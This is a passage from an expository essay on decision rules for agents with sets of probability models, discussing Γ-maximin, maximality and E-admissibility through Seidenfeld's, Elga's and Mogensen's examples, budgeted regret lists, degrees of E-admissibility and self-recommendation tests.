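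I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent with a single model would never do this. Suppose a table lists the actions in rows and the possible pieces of evidence in columns, with each entry giving the action's expected utility after that evidence. An agent who doesn't look at the evidence must choose the same row for every column and gets that row's average, while an agent who looks can choose the best entry in each column. The average of the best entries is at least as high as the best row's average, so looking can't lower the agent's expected utility.

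For example, if the agent knew that urn X held only black marbles and urn Y only white ones, it would bet after learning "X" and decline after learning "Y". Looking first would then be worth 1.5, compared with 1 for betting blind. Evidence counts as free here only if it doesn't change the value of the outcomes. Being told how a novel ends doesn't count, because it can make the novel less enjoyable to read.

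Good's argument fails for Γ-maximin because the worst model can depend on what the agent observes. After "X", the worst model is one in which urn X has no black marbles, and after "Y", it is one in which urn Y has none. The urns can't both lack black marbles, since there are ten in all. Before looking, the agent applies one model at a time to the whole problem, and none of the models combines the two worst cases.

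Dilation is not in itself a mistake, because the agent was already uncertain about the urns and the evidence only made that uncertainty relevant to the bet. Bradley and Steele therefore keep the usual method of learning with a set of models, updating each model by Bayes' rule, and look for the fault in the decision rule.

### Whether the elimination rules can make evidence unwelcome

Under maximality or E-admissibility, an agent who has learned which urn it is may either bet or decline. Suppose the agent can pay 0.1 to avoid learning this. Betting blind is then worth 0.9. Learning the urn is worth 1 if the agent would then bet whichever urn it is, and 0 if it would decline either way. A sophisticated agent who can't predict its own later choice can't tell whether learning the urn is better than betting blind.

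Bradley and Steele examine a permissive rule that, like maximality, keeps every option that no other option dominates. They prove that this rule sometimes permits an agent to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires it. They note that, according to earlier work, no rule for sets of models does better. They conclude that a rule that only permits such payments is preferable to one that sometimes requires them, as Γ-maximin does.

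E-admissibility has a stronger defence, because Good's theorem still applies to each model separately. Under any one model, looking at the evidence and then choosing by that model is at least as good as not looking, so if avoiding the evidence costs anything, no plan that avoids it is best under any model. E-admissibility therefore rules out paying to avoid evidence when the agent compares whole plans, and the agent can carry out the plan it adopts without ever choosing an action that the rule eliminates. The rule still permits paying when later choices are left open, which is awkward, but the agent would then pay only because it feared what it might do after looking, not because the evidence itself was unwelcome.

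### Rectangular model sets

A defender of Γ-maximin can also respond by changing the model set. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, require that preferences be *dynamically consistent*. Roughly, if two plans are the same up to now and the agent will prefer the first whatever it learns next, it must already prefer the first. They show that a Γ-maximin agent is dynamically consistent exactly when it updates each model by Bayes' rule and its model set is *rectangular*. The published version, Epstein and Schneider (2003), compares this with the Bayesian result that an expected-utility maximiser is dynamically consistent exactly when it updates by Bayes' rule.

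A rectangular set lets the agent combine the first step of one model with the later steps of others. For a single coin toss, the condition is that if m, m′ and m″ are in the set, so is the model that gives each state s the probability

m(heads) × m′(s | heads) + m(tails) × m″(s | tails),

where m′(s | heads) is the probability that m′ gives to s after heads.

In Seidenfeld's example, the agent's original set of models is not rectangular. The coin has no connection with E, so every model in the set gives E the same probability after heads as after tails. To make the set rectangular, the agent must add a model on which E has probability 0.25 after heads and 0.75 after tails. On that model, F after heads and G after tails each pay out with probability 0.25, so the lowest expected utility of the mixed action drops from 0.5 to 0.25.

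At a price of 0.40, the mixed action now has a lowest expected gain of −0.15. The agent waits for the coin and takes the sure 0.05, and it would choose the same plan at the start. It never refuses free information now, because looking only adds to the plans it can choose from, and it will carry out the plan it picks. Clifton's objection to mixtures no longer applies either, because the agent has no preference for the coin toss over H that could disappear when the coin lands.

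To be consistent in this way, the agent must take seriously models on which a fair coin predicts E, although it knows that the coin doesn't. It also ends up with a gain of 0.05, which is less than the 0.10 that the agent who refused to look gained on every one of its original models.

Enlarging the set can discard much of what the agent knows. Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, so the agent knows that the probability of drawing red is 1/3. Suppose that the agent will first learn whether the ball is yellow. In one of its models there are no yellow balls, and in another there are no black ones. The rectangular set includes a model that combines the first model's zero probability of yellow with the second's probability of 1 that a ball that isn't yellow is red. In this combined model, the ball is sure to be red. At the other extreme, the set includes a model in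 which the probability of red is only 1/9.

With this set, Γ-maximin gives a bet on "black or yellow" a score of 0 and a bet on "red or yellow" a score of 1/3. So the agent no longer makes the choices that Ellsberg's subjects made, even though much of Γ-maximin's appeal is that it explains those choices. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge dynamic consistency may be limiting, but think it is intuitive in a wide range of situations. They also value it because, without it, theorists disagree about how to update a set of models.

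Whether a set of models is rectangular depends on the order in which information arrives. Their theory fixes that order in advance, and an agent who expected to learn first whether the ball was red might need a different set. The requirement is most natural when the agent is uncertain about each step separately. Engineers who think that the chance of a flood might change unpredictably every year can start with a range for each year and combine the ranges freely. But an agent who is sure that the same unknown chance applies every year has good reason not to combine the ranges this way.

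### Elga's two bets

Seidenfeld's example counts against Γ-maximin and in favour of E-admissibility. Elga has an example that is harder on the elimination rules, and he uses it to argue that perfectly rational agents never have a set of models at all. Suppose that the agent's probability p for rain tomorrow ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Someone offers two bets, one immediately after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
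- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

The agent knows from the start that it will get both offers, learns nothing about the weather between them, and cares only about money, with each dollar worth the same.

| Bets taken | Expected gain | Range over the model set | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | never |
| A only | 15 − 25p | −5 to 12.5 | p is at most 0.4 |
| B only | 25p − 10 | −7.5 to 10 | p is at least 0.6 |
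| Both | 5 | 5 | p is from 0.4 to 0.6 |

Taken separately, bets A and B are each incomparable with not betting, so maximality and E-admissibility permit the agent to decline A and then decline B. But declining both gives up a sure gain of $5. An agent with a single probability p would never decline both, because A is worth taking if p is below 0.6 and B is worth taking if p is above 0.4. Narrowing the range of probabilities does not avoid the problem, since Elga can construct a suitable pair of bets for any agent whose probability for some event is not exact.

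Elga originally thought that Γ-maximin had the same fault, but he withdrew the charge in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), partly because of Seidenfeld's arguments. A sophisticated Γ-maximin agent foresees that if it takes A, it will also take B, because holding both guarantees $5, while A alone has a lowest expected gain of −$5. It also foresees that if it declines A, it will decline B, because B alone has a lowest expected gain of −$7.50. It therefore compares a guaranteed $5 with nothing and takes both bets. Elga adds that the rule still leads agents to pay to avoid information.

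The same backward reasoning does not solve the problem for maximality. After taking A, the agent may still decline B, because B adds 25p − 10 to the agent's expected gain, which is negative when p is below 0.4. So neither accepting nor declining A guarantees the $5. A rectangular set doesn't help either, because no evidence arrives between the offers and there is nothing to recombine.

A rule that puts one exact value on each bet avoids the problem. Under the midpoint rule, bet A is worth $3.75 and bet B is worth $1.25, so the agent takes both. Elga replies that such a rule defeats the purpose of using a set of probabilities, because an exact price is as hard to justify as an exact probability. In one of his examples, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag, and the agent has to judge how likely the next object is to be toothpaste.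 If the agent's probabilities range from 10% to 80%, the midpoint rule values a ticket that pays $100 for toothpaste at exactly $45.

### Remembering past choices

The agent could avoid declining both bets by letting its first choice affect its second. In one version, after declining A, the agent discards the models on which A was worth taking. This leaves only values of p from 0.6 to 0.8. B has an expected gain of at least $5 on all of them, so the agent takes B.

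Elga objects that this changes the agent's beliefs without evidence. Suppose someone could reasonably wear either an uncomfortable rain poncho or a suede jacket that water would ruin. On this proposal, putting on the poncho would make them confident that it will rain, and putting on the jacket would make them confident that it will stay dry. The objection is decisive if the models represent what the evidence supports, because the agent's choice of clothes is not evidence about rain.

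In another version, the agent's beliefs stay the same, but when it declines A it also plans to take B, and it then carries out the plan. The rules already allow such a plan if the agent applies them to the whole sequence. Taking both bets is better than taking neither on every model, so maximality and E-admissibility both eliminate "decline both" and keep the other three plans.

Elga answers with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation she has declined A and now considers B. In the other, nobody ever offered her A. Her beliefs about rain are the same in both, and so are the consequences of taking or declining B. Elga concludes that the same responses to B must be rational in both situations, so if B is optional when offered alone, it is also optional after she has declined A. He finds a rule against breaking plans no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors,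 unless breaking a plan loses her something she cares about. He raises the same objection to the view that a sequence of choices can be irrational even if each choice in it is rational.

Defenders of resolute choice reply that people who keep their plans sometimes do better by their own standards than people who don't. Keeping the plan is also easy for Sally, because her rule permits her to take B and she has no reason to avoid anything the plan involves. A resolute Γ-maximin agent in Seidenfeld's example, by contrast, had to buy F when its own rule required taking the sure payment.

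If only future consequences matter, then, Sally doesn't have to take B after declining A. But she can still decide in advance to take at least one bet, and then do so. An agent who regularly gets offers like Elga's has a good practical reason to adopt such a policy, because declining them all is worse on every model.

### Accepting that the agent may decline both

Levi accepts that an agent may decline both bets. He holds that an agent need not choose by the same permissible model on two occasions. The agent may decline A because it is a bad bet if p is 0.8, and decline B because it is a bad bet if p is 0.1. He thinks forbidding this would make probability judgements too rigid over time.

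In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) also reject Elga's conclusion. They argue that his assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong and that an agent with a set of models can choose reasonably over time.

Elga supports his premise that a perfectly rational agent takes at least one of the bets only by asking readers to imagine someone who declines both, knowing about both offers in advance and caring only about money. He expects readers to agree that something has gone wrong. Most people probably will, but Sally's case makes it hard to say which choice was the mistake. When she declined A, she was still free to take B, and taking A alone might have lost her $10. By the time she considered B, the sure $5 was no longer available, and her choice was the same as if nobody had offered her A.

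Levi's answer is more convincing when the second offer comes as a surprise or years later, because the agent never had a chance to compare the four combinations. In Elga's case the agent can compare them before the first offer, and taking both bets is better than taking neither under every model in its set. An agent who makes this comparison and still declines both ignores a ranking that holds under all its models.

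## How many actions survive, and how to choose among them

An elimination rule gives little guidance if it rules out almost no actions. When F and G are also available, maximality keeps any sure payment of at least 0.25 if p ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, and any of at least 0.01 if p ranges from 0.01 to 0.99. Γ-maximin is instead extremely cautious. With the wider range, it selects a sure 0.02 over F because F is worth only 0.01 on the least favourable model, even though F is worth 0.99 on the most favourable one. Critics therefore object that once a model set is wide enough to express serious ignorance, the elimination rules permit nearly everything and the worst-case rules depend only on the least favourable models.

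This objection to E-admissibility is weaker on this menu, because the rule never keeps a sure payment below 0.5, however wide the range becomes. But it still doesn't settle the choice between F and G. The problem is most serious when an action's effects extend far into the future, as in a debate about charitable giving.

### Charity and the far future

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, compares two donations. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for bed nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that it saves a young child's life for about $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children, at an average cost of about $7,500 each. A donor who wants only to do the most good, counting everyone equally, would seem bound to choose the nets. Mogensen argues that such a donor need not prefer them. His argument has four premises:

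1. Nearly all of the difference in expected value between two donations comes from their long-run effects.
2. The evidence about those effects is so poor that the donor should have a set of models instead of a single one.
3. The set is wide enough that at least one model in it favours Make-A-Wish.
4. Maximality is a plausible enough rule that nobody can dismiss it.

The donor need not prefer Make-A-Wish either, because other models favour the nets.

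The long-run effects of bed nets are hard to assess. When more children survive, the population may grow, but parents may also have fewer children, and studies disagree about whether the fall in births offsets the lives saved. A larger population could damage the environment or speed up invention. Any of these changes might slightly alter the chance of human extinction. Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that cutting this chance by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. At that rate, raising the chance of extinction by one in ten quadrillion is enough to cancel the benefit of saving one life. To prefer the nets on every model, a donor has to be able to rule out even an increase that small.

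Mogensen admits he cannot prove the third premise, because nobody has a good account of how wide a set the evidence requires. One proposal is that the set should cover every chance the evidence leaves open. The philosopher James Joyce gave a counterexample in which someone draws a coin, black on one side and grey on the other, from an urn where every coin biased towards black has a partner equally biased towards grey. The coin could have any bias, but the symmetry makes the probability of black exactly one half. Mogensen therefore relies on the intuition that evidence about the far future is too ambiguous to exclude models favouring Make-A-Wish, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who denies it.

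With only two donations to choose from, E-admissibility gives the same answer as maximality, but with more options it may rule out Make-A-Wish. Suppose Make-A-Wish does better than bed nets on one model because that model predicts that bed nets will cause harmful population growth. Family planning presumably does even better on that model. On a model that predicts a different harm, a different remedy will do better. If, for each model, some remedy is better than Make-A-Wish, E-admissibility eliminates Make-A-Wish, but maximality may keep it. Mogensen is unsure that suitable remedies exist, since a family planning programme may also fail or have side effects that nobody can foresee.

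He prefers maximality partly because he thinks E-admissibility forbids the choices people usually make between Ellsberg's bets. This reason is weak, because Ellsberg's subjects choose between two bets at a time, and maximality and E-admissibility permit the same choices when there are only two options. His stronger reason is that comparing actions in pairs isn't enough to determine which ones E-admissibility permits.

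Mogensen expects the argument to extend to other health charities and, more tentatively, to projects that aim to prevent human extinction, because there is little evidence that those projects work. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but he can't find a decision theory that gives serious weight to the far future and supports those rankings without understating the uncertainty.

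### The unawareness argument

DiGiovanni's *unawareness argument* reaches a similar conclusion about all actions. People have never even thought of many of the ways their actions could turn out, so their uncertainty goes beyond not knowing the probabilities of a list of outcomes. The argument has a normative, a conceptual and an empirical premise:

- To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, it is not enough that the action seems good by some rule of thumb. The agent must have reason to expect that an idealised version of itself, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give the action a higher expected value.
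- An agent with only a coarse understanding of the consequences should have an equally indeterminate estimate of their value. An informal best guess is no exception.
- People's understanding of the total consequences of their actions is so coarse that these estimates don't settle which action is better.

It follows that an impartial concern for consequences gives nobody a reason to prefer any action to any other.

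In 2026 the EA Forum held a competition for critiques of the argument. PhilEvents' *CFP* (2026) invited entrants to attack a premise, deny that the conclusion follows, or accept the conclusion and say what an altruist should do anyway. The competition received 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026). Thornley won first prize for his reply about third options and lotteries. Magnus Vinding, who wrote about degrees of justification, shared second prize with the pseudonymous "Impartial Partially", who defended a form of *bracketing*, which roughly means setting aside the effects an agent is clueless about.

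The judges, DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Clifton, withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or an original solution. According to *Results*, the winning essays had not significantly changed their minds. This is weak evidence that the argument is sound, since one judge had written it and another had defended a similar one.

### Whether permitting many actions is a fault

The natural reply to the critics is that a permissive verdict is correct when the evidence is thin. Mogensen quotes Bradley and Steele's remark that maximality "does not contrive a preference between incommensurable options where there is none". A rule that always selects a winner must rely on something beyond the evidence, such as weights that the agent can't justify or, for Γ-maximin, pessimism. Defenders of Γ-maximin can't use this reply, because their rule selects a winner however little the agent knows.

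How many actions maximality eliminates also varies widely between problems. *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty* (Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes, 2024) gives an example with ten stocks and rough limits on the probabilities of five economic scenarios. Maximality eliminates four of the stocks.

In another of their examples, a program must predict which of three labels apply to an item, and it loses one point for each mistake. The first label has a probability between 0.4 and 0.8 of applying, the second between 0.2 and 0.6, and the third between 0.1 and 0.7. Maximality and E-admissibility both keep all eight possible predictions, because each range includes values above and below one half, so each prediction is best on some model. Keeping all eight seems right, since the evidence does not show whether any label is more likely than not to apply. Someone who wants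 a shorter list should look for better evidence or question whether the ranges are too wide.

The reply works for preferences, but the agent still has to act. DiGiovanni points out that people can choose for reasons other than an impartial comparison of consequences. This answer is incomplete, as a competition judge quoted in *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* explains. Any plausible moral view says that, other things being equal, a person should save two drowning children instead of one. That is a judgement about consequences, and the long-run effects of saving a second child are as obscure as those of bed nets. A view that relies on other reasons still has to explain how it can make this comparison without reintroducing cluelessness.

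### Picking freely or keeping the status quo

Levi's security test and the midpoint rule each narrow the choice by adding a second standard. An agent who doesn't want one can pick any surviving action, perhaps at random. Alternatively, the agent can follow Bewley's inertia assumption and keep the status quo unless another action is better on every model.

dan.pandori (2026), in *The Learning Trap*, compares these two policies in a simulation, in reply to the unawareness argument. Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the essay and the code, and dan.pandori checked the code and reproduced the results. In the main simulation, an agent has 500 steps. At each step it can try one of ten interventions or take a safe option worth 0. The true value of each intervention comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about half of the interventions do harm.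 Trying one gives a noisy reading of its value. The agents with a model set start with expected values from −1.5 to 1.5 for every intervention.

| Agent | How it chooses | Average total value over 300 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Draws a possible value for each intervention from its current beliefs and takes the highest if it is above 0 | about 661 |
| Free picker | Picks at random among the options it has not eliminated | about 670 |
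| Defaulter | Tries an intervention only if its lowest expected value is above 0 | 0 |
| Random | Picks any intervention at random | about 0 |

For comparison, an agent who knew the best intervention from the start would average about 770. The free picker does nearly as well because its ranges shrink as it learns. After n trials of an intervention, the range of expected values is 12/(n + 4) wide, so the width falls from 3 to 0.5 after 20 trials. The free picker begins with all eleven options, has fewer than two left on average by step 100, and ends with one. It eliminates options by interval dominance, which matches maximality here if the starting expectations for different interventions can vary independently.

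The design guarantees the defaulter's zero, because every intervention starts with a lowest expected value of −1.5, so the defaulter never tries one and never learns anything that would raise that value. The free picker's result is more informative, because it shows that an agent can respect incomparability and still learn about as well as a Bayesian. Bewley's agent could avoid getting stuck on the default if it compared whole plans, since a plan to experiment for a while might, under every model, be better than never acting.

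The success of free picking depends on feedback, which nobody gets about the far future. A second simulation removes that feedback. The agent chooses once between two actions with equal and opposite values, and its best guess about which is better is unrelated to which one actually is. Over 200,000 trials, acting on the best guess yielded an average value of 0.001, no better than a coin toss. dan.pandori accepts that the unawareness argument is right about isolated choices of this kind.

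The essay's main reply is that altruists choose policies, and that acting reveals considerations they had missed. In a third model, an agent can stay in a familiar field worth 1 per step, or enter an unfamiliar one and find out how it works. With probability q, the new field is worth 2 per step. Otherwise the agent loses 50 on first contact and goes back. Entering has the higher expected value if q is above roughly 50/(50 + T), where T is the number of steps. This threshold is 0.34 for 100 steps and 0.09 for 500. If q ranges from 0.15 to 0.9, entering is better for every q in the range over 500 steps, so maximality requires it. Over 100 steps, maximality permits either policy because the threshold falls inside the range.

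DiGiovanni answered in the comments that he had never recommended inaction, because the argument gives no impartial reason to favour inaction either. He also objected that discovering some new considerations is much easier than discovering all those that determine whether an action does more good than harm. Finally, the agent may not know T. If T could be anything from 50 to 500, the threshold for q could be as high as one half, and the two policies are incomparable again. dan.pandori replied that they disagree mainly about the empirical question of how much experience reduces cluelessness about the long term. The simulations can't settle this, because their design fixes how much the agent learns.

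### A limit on the number of actions

A person who has to inspect each surviving action may want a short list. Nakharutai and colleagues let the agent set a budget, k, and look for the list of k actions that leaves the least regret about the actions it omits. Let L(B, A) be the largest amount, on any model in the set, by which the expected utility of B exceeds that of A. They measure the regret of a list S in two ways:

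- *Minimax*: the lowest value, for any A in S, of the highest L(B, A) for any B outside S.
- *Maximin*: the highest value, for any B outside S, of the lowest L(B, A) for any A in S.

Minimax and maximin both describe a game against an opponent who wants the agent to regret the list. Under minimax, the agent picks one action from the list first, and the opponent then names the omitted action that makes it look worst. Under maximin, the opponent names an omitted action first, and the agent answers with the best reply on the list. If the regret of the best list is below zero, the list contains every action that maximality keeps, and the rule returns only those actions.

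With a budget of one, both versions are ordinary minimax regret, which picks H from F, G and H when p ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. They also agree when the budget is two:

| List of two actions | Regret |
|---|---|
| **F and G** | **0.15** |
| F and H | 0.35 |
| G and H | 0.35 |

The larger budget returns F and G and drops H. This makes sense for a list, because F and G each do well where the other does poorly. But it means an agent can't build the list by adding one action at a time, and shouldn't read the list as a ranking.

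The minimax and maximin versions differ in larger problems. In the example with three labels and a budget of two, minimax returns opposite predictions, one with only the first label and one with only the other two. Maximin returns two predictions that include the first label and omit the second, differing only on the third. Nakharutai and colleagues also generated 500 problems, each with 20 actions, six of which survived maximality. With a budget of six, the maximin list contained only surviving actions in every problem, but the minimax list did so in 44% of them. In the rest, the minimax list included actions that another action beats on every model. The researchers recommend maximin when the computation is feasible. It becomes very slow in large problems, but a small budget keeps it manageable.

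The budget depends on how many actions a person can inspect, not on the evidence, so leaving an action off the list doesn't make it impermissible. If the list has two or more actions, the person still has to choose among them.

### How much of the model set supports an action

E-admissibility does not distinguish an action that is best on one model from an action that is best on nearly all of them. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, propose measuring this difference by an action's *maximal extent*, the greatest distance between two models on which the action is best. If the models are experts' opinions, the maximal extent is how far two experts can disagree while both recommend the action.

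Their worked example adds a fourth action, K, to the menu of F, G and H, and lets p range from 0.3 to 0.8.

| Action | Utility if E happens | Utility if E does not happen | Best when | Maximal extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 0 | p is from 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.3 |
| G | 0 | 1 | p is from 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 |
| H | 0.4 | 0.4 | never | none |
| K | 0.6 | 11/35 (about 0.31) | never | none |

Maximality keeps all four actions, while E-admissibility keeps only F and G. F has the greater extent, so an agent could choose it for that reason.

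With more than two states, the models that support an action might form a long, thin region, which has a large extent but contains few models. Jansen and colleagues therefore add a *uniform extent*, half the width of the largest regular shape that fits inside the region. In this example, the uniform extent is 0.15 for F and 0.1 for G, so the order stays the same.

They also rank actions that are best on no model by how close each comes to being E-admissible. Their intermediate rule allows an action to match different rivals on different models, as maximality does, but only if those models are close enough together. K does at least as well as F when p is at most 0.44, and at least as well as G when p is at least about 0.533, so it passes if the models may differ by about 0.093 in p. H needs p to be at least 0.6 to match G and exactly 0.3 to match K, so it passes only if the models may differ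 by 0.3. Γ-maximin ranks H and K equally, because each has a lowest expected utility of 0.4, but by this standard K is much closer to being E-admissible. This ranking is sensible, since K is better than H at every p above 0.3.

Using extents to choose between F and G is harder to defend, because it treats distance in p as a measure of support. Suppose the agent describes the same models by the odds against E, which run from 0.25 to about 2.33. F is then best over a length of 0.75 and G over 1.33, so G now has the greater extent. Averaging over the models with equal weights has the same fault. The ranking also depends on where the set ends. With the earlier range of 0.25 to 0.75 for p, F and G tie.

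Nakharutai and colleagues point out that similar actions can also lower each other's scores when each is scored separately. If two variants of F were each best over half of F's range, each would have an extent of 0.15, and G would rank first. A budgeted list avoids this by evaluating the actions together.

### Whether a rule recommends itself

The proposals so far add something to an elimination rule, but we can also use the rule itself to evaluate ways of picking among the actions it permits. *On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023) developed this idea as a test of decision theories. In the test, an agent has to choose a decision rule before it knows which choice it will face. A rule is *self-recommending* if it permits choosing itself and *self-undermining* if it does not.

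Pettigrew argues that a decision rule cannot be correct if it is self-undermining, meaning that it deems its own use impermissible. If the rule were right about what is permissible, it would be right about this too, but it is hard to see how following a correct rule could be impermissible. He thinks this test is fairer than an argument like Elga's, which judges a rule by one unfavourable sequence of bets and ignores how it performs elsewhere. Passing the test does little to show that a rule is correct, since a rule that permits every action also permits its own use.

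An earlier blog post, *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities*, applied the test to choices among three options with two states. The agent's probability for the first state ranged from 0.3 to 0.4, every combination of whole-number payoffs up to some maximum was equally likely, and the agent picked at random when a rule permitted several options. Γ-maximin, E-admissibility and maximality all failed because, by each rule's own standard, the agent would do better to maximise expected utility with a probability of 0.35.

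A simpler case shows why. Suppose an agent whose p ranges from 0.25 to 0.75 will have to choose between F and a sure payment, which is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1 and has no connection with E. E-admissibility and maximality both require F if the payment is below 0.25 and the payment if it is above 0.75. In between, they permit either. The agent could toss a fair coin in those cases, or could take F whenever the payment is below 0.5. Payments between 0.25 and 0.75 then contribute the following amounts to its expected utility:

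- coin toss: 0.25p + 0.125
- cut-off at 0.5: 0.25p + 0.156

The cut-off does better than the coin toss by about 0.031 on every model, so both rules eliminate the coin toss. An agent who tosses a coin turns down a payment of 0.7 as often as a payment of 0.3. With the cut-off, the agent accepts the larger payments and refuses the smaller ones, which helps whatever the value of p.

Γ-maximin fails in a similar case. Suppose the bet is equally likely to be F or G. An agent using Γ-maximin accepts any payment above 0.25, so offers between 0.25 and 0.75 contribute 0.25 to the expected payoff. If the agent instead accepts only payments above 0.5, the same offers contribute about 0.281 under every model. Γ-maximin therefore ranks the 0.5 cut-off above the policy of applying Γ-maximin to each offer.

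Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, have since revised the verdict. They conclude that the popular rules for sets of models never straightforwardly undermine themselves, but often require the agent to pick as an expected utility maximiser would, and often forbid picking at random. In the example with F, an agent who uses the cut-off never takes an action that E-admissibility or maximality eliminates, so it follows both rules, and the only mistake is to choose by coin toss. Separating the rule from the way of picking among the actions it allows helps Γ-maximin less in the second example, because the rule itself forbids the bet at every payment between 0.25 and 0.5, where the cut-off requires it.

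The test lets the agent use any model in the set, so any cut-off from 0.25 to 0.75 is permissible. A cut-off at 0.6, for example, is the best one when p is 0.6. But the agent must use the same cut-off for every payment it might receive. Levi's agent, who may choose by a different model on each occasion, would have to give up some of that freedom when it can plan for a range of offers in advance.

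This requirement depends on the agent having probabilities for the offers. If the agent knew that the payment would be 0.4, no action would beat the coin toss on every model, because the coin toss, F and the payment are all equally good when p is 0.4. An agent under Knightian uncertainty may know as little about its future choices as it does about E. If one of its models has p at 0.4 and the payment certain to be 0.4, the coin toss survives.

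## Whether the rules represent model uncertainty faithfully

An agent uses a set of models so that its choices reflect its uncertainty, but some of the information in the set may never affect those choices. If a decision rule gives the same results for two different sets, the difference between them doesn't affect what the agent does. A bare list of models can also leave out features of the agent's uncertainty, so that information is lost before the rule is applied.

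### Which model sets a rule can distinguish

A rule distinguishes two model sets if it permits different actions for them on at least one menu. Suppose one agent knows that a coin favours heads, so the probability of heads, p, is above 0.5. A second agent knows only that the coin doesn't favour tails, so p might also be exactly 0.5. Each can take a sure 0.5 or a bet that pays 1 on heads. The bet is better on every model in the first agent's set, but the two actions tie on the second agent's model with p = 0.5.

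Γ-maximin treats both agents alike. If a set leaves out its lower end, the bet has no lowest expected utility, so the rule uses the highest number that the bet's expected utility never falls below. That number is 0.5 for both agents, so both may take the sure payment, although the first agent knows that the bet is better. Schervish and colleagues give a similar case with actions F and H. If p is above 0.4 and at most 0.75, both actions score 0.4, but F unanimously dominates H. An agent could avoid this by removing dominated actions before applying the rule.

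Γ-maximin also gives each action the same score whether the set contains only the probabilities 0.25 and 0.75 or every probability between them as well, because an action's lowest expected utility is always at one end of the range.

Maximality does better with the two coins, because it eliminates the sure payment only for the agent who knows that the coin favours heads. An observer who saw which options it eliminates from many menus could work out both ends of the agent's range of probabilities and whether each end belongs to the set, but not whether the set has a gap in the middle.

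With three or more states, maximality can also fail to distinguish sets of models that differ only at the boundary. Each model is a point in a triangle (or its higher-dimensional equivalent), and comparing two actions divides the triangle with a straight line. Suppose that part of a straight edge of the set is missing. A line along that edge still touches the part that remains, so we can tell from the comparison that some of the edge belongs to the set, but not where the missing part begins. Maximality therefore gives the same verdicts with and without the boundary model that decides Schervish and colleagues' three-state example.

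E-admissibility can detect every model in the set. Take any number c between 0 and 1, and let the agent choose among three options:

- a bet on E at price c, with expected gain p − c
- the opposite side of that bet, with expected gain c − p
- no bet, with expected gain 0

Not betting is best only if p equals c, so it survives E-admissibility exactly when c is in the set. By varying c, an observer could recover the whole set, including any gaps. Under maximality, not betting also survives whenever c lies between two models in the set. With more states, the same test works if the agent can take either side of a bet on each state.

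| Two model sets | Γ-maximin | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| p above 0.5, or p at least 0.5 | same verdicts | different | different |
| Only 0.25 and 0.75, or everything from 0.25 to 0.75 | same verdicts | same verdicts | different |
| Every p except 0.5, or every p | same verdicts | same verdicts | different |

Sensitivity to a single value of p matters little in practice, because an agent will rarely have evidence that excludes 0.5 but not 0.5001. A wide gap matters more, because it can arise whenever two experts disagree.

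Levi traces maximality's limitation to the information it uses, which is only a list of which actions beat which others on every model. The rule permits any action that comes first in some ranking consistent with that list. For F, G and H with p from 0.25 to 0.75, the list is empty, so all six ways of ranking the three actions without ties are consistent with it. H comes first in two of them, so maximality permits H. But the models produce only four of the six rankings, and F or G comes first in each.

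The same limitation appears in Levi's two gambling problems, where maximality permits abstaining in both but E-admissibility permits it only in the second. The two rules agree when the menu includes every lottery, but this does not satisfy Levi, who thinks such menus are the exception. He points out that if every menu were like this, nobody could face a choice between just two options.

### Whether maximality uses only the endpoints

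Critics of maximality object to this insensitivity. Suppose an agent's probability for E ranges from 0.45 to 0.65. The critics say that maximality in effect replaces this interval with its two endpoints. They add that the agent reaches the same verdicts as a Bayesian who assigns E a probability of 0.5, so it makes no difference that most of the interval lies above 0.5.

The first claim is correct for any comparison between two actions, since an action that is better at both ends is better everywhere in between. An agent who asks whether F is better than H on every model therefore gets the right answer by checking the ends, so this is hardly a fault in maximality.

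E-admissibility can keep an action when the set contains a whole interval of probabilities but eliminate it when the set contains only the interval's two ends. If H pays 0.6 instead of 0.4 and p again ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, H is the best of the three actions when p is between 0.4 and 0.6, so E-admissibility keeps it. If the set contains only the two ends, G is best at 0.25 and F is best at 0.75, so the rule eliminates H. Maximality keeps H in both cases.

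The claim about the even-odds Bayesian is wrong. A bet that wins 1 if E happens and loses 1 if it doesn't has an expected gain of 0 for the Bayesian and between −0.1 and 0.3 for the agent with the range of probabilities, so both may accept or refuse it. If the payoff rises by 0.05 whether or not E happens, the Bayesian must accept, but maximality still lets the other agent refuse, because the expected gain could be −0.05.

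Because of the tilt towards E, maximality requires the agent to bet on E once the bonus exceeds 0.1, but to bet against E only once the bonus exceeds 0.3. The Bayesian would take either bet for any bonus, however small. Without a bonus, new evidence that is 1.25 times as likely if E is true as if it is false raises the agent's lowest probability for E from 0.45 to about 0.506, so maximality then requires an even-money bet on E. Maximality would require a bet against E only if the evidence were more than 1.86 times as likely if E is false as if it is true.

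Part of the objection still holds. With no bonus and no new evidence, maximality permits a bet on or against E, even though three quarters of the agent's interval lies above 0.5. But that fraction supports a bet on E only if equal lengths of the interval should get equal weight, which again depends on how the agent describes the models.

The critics also compare maximality to motivated reasoning, because one unfavourable model is enough to block a preference, however unlikely that model is. This would be a serious problem if the agent could add a model after seeing which action it would keep from being ruled out, but an agent who fixes the set of models before seeing the available actions can't do that.

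### Whether the set must be convex

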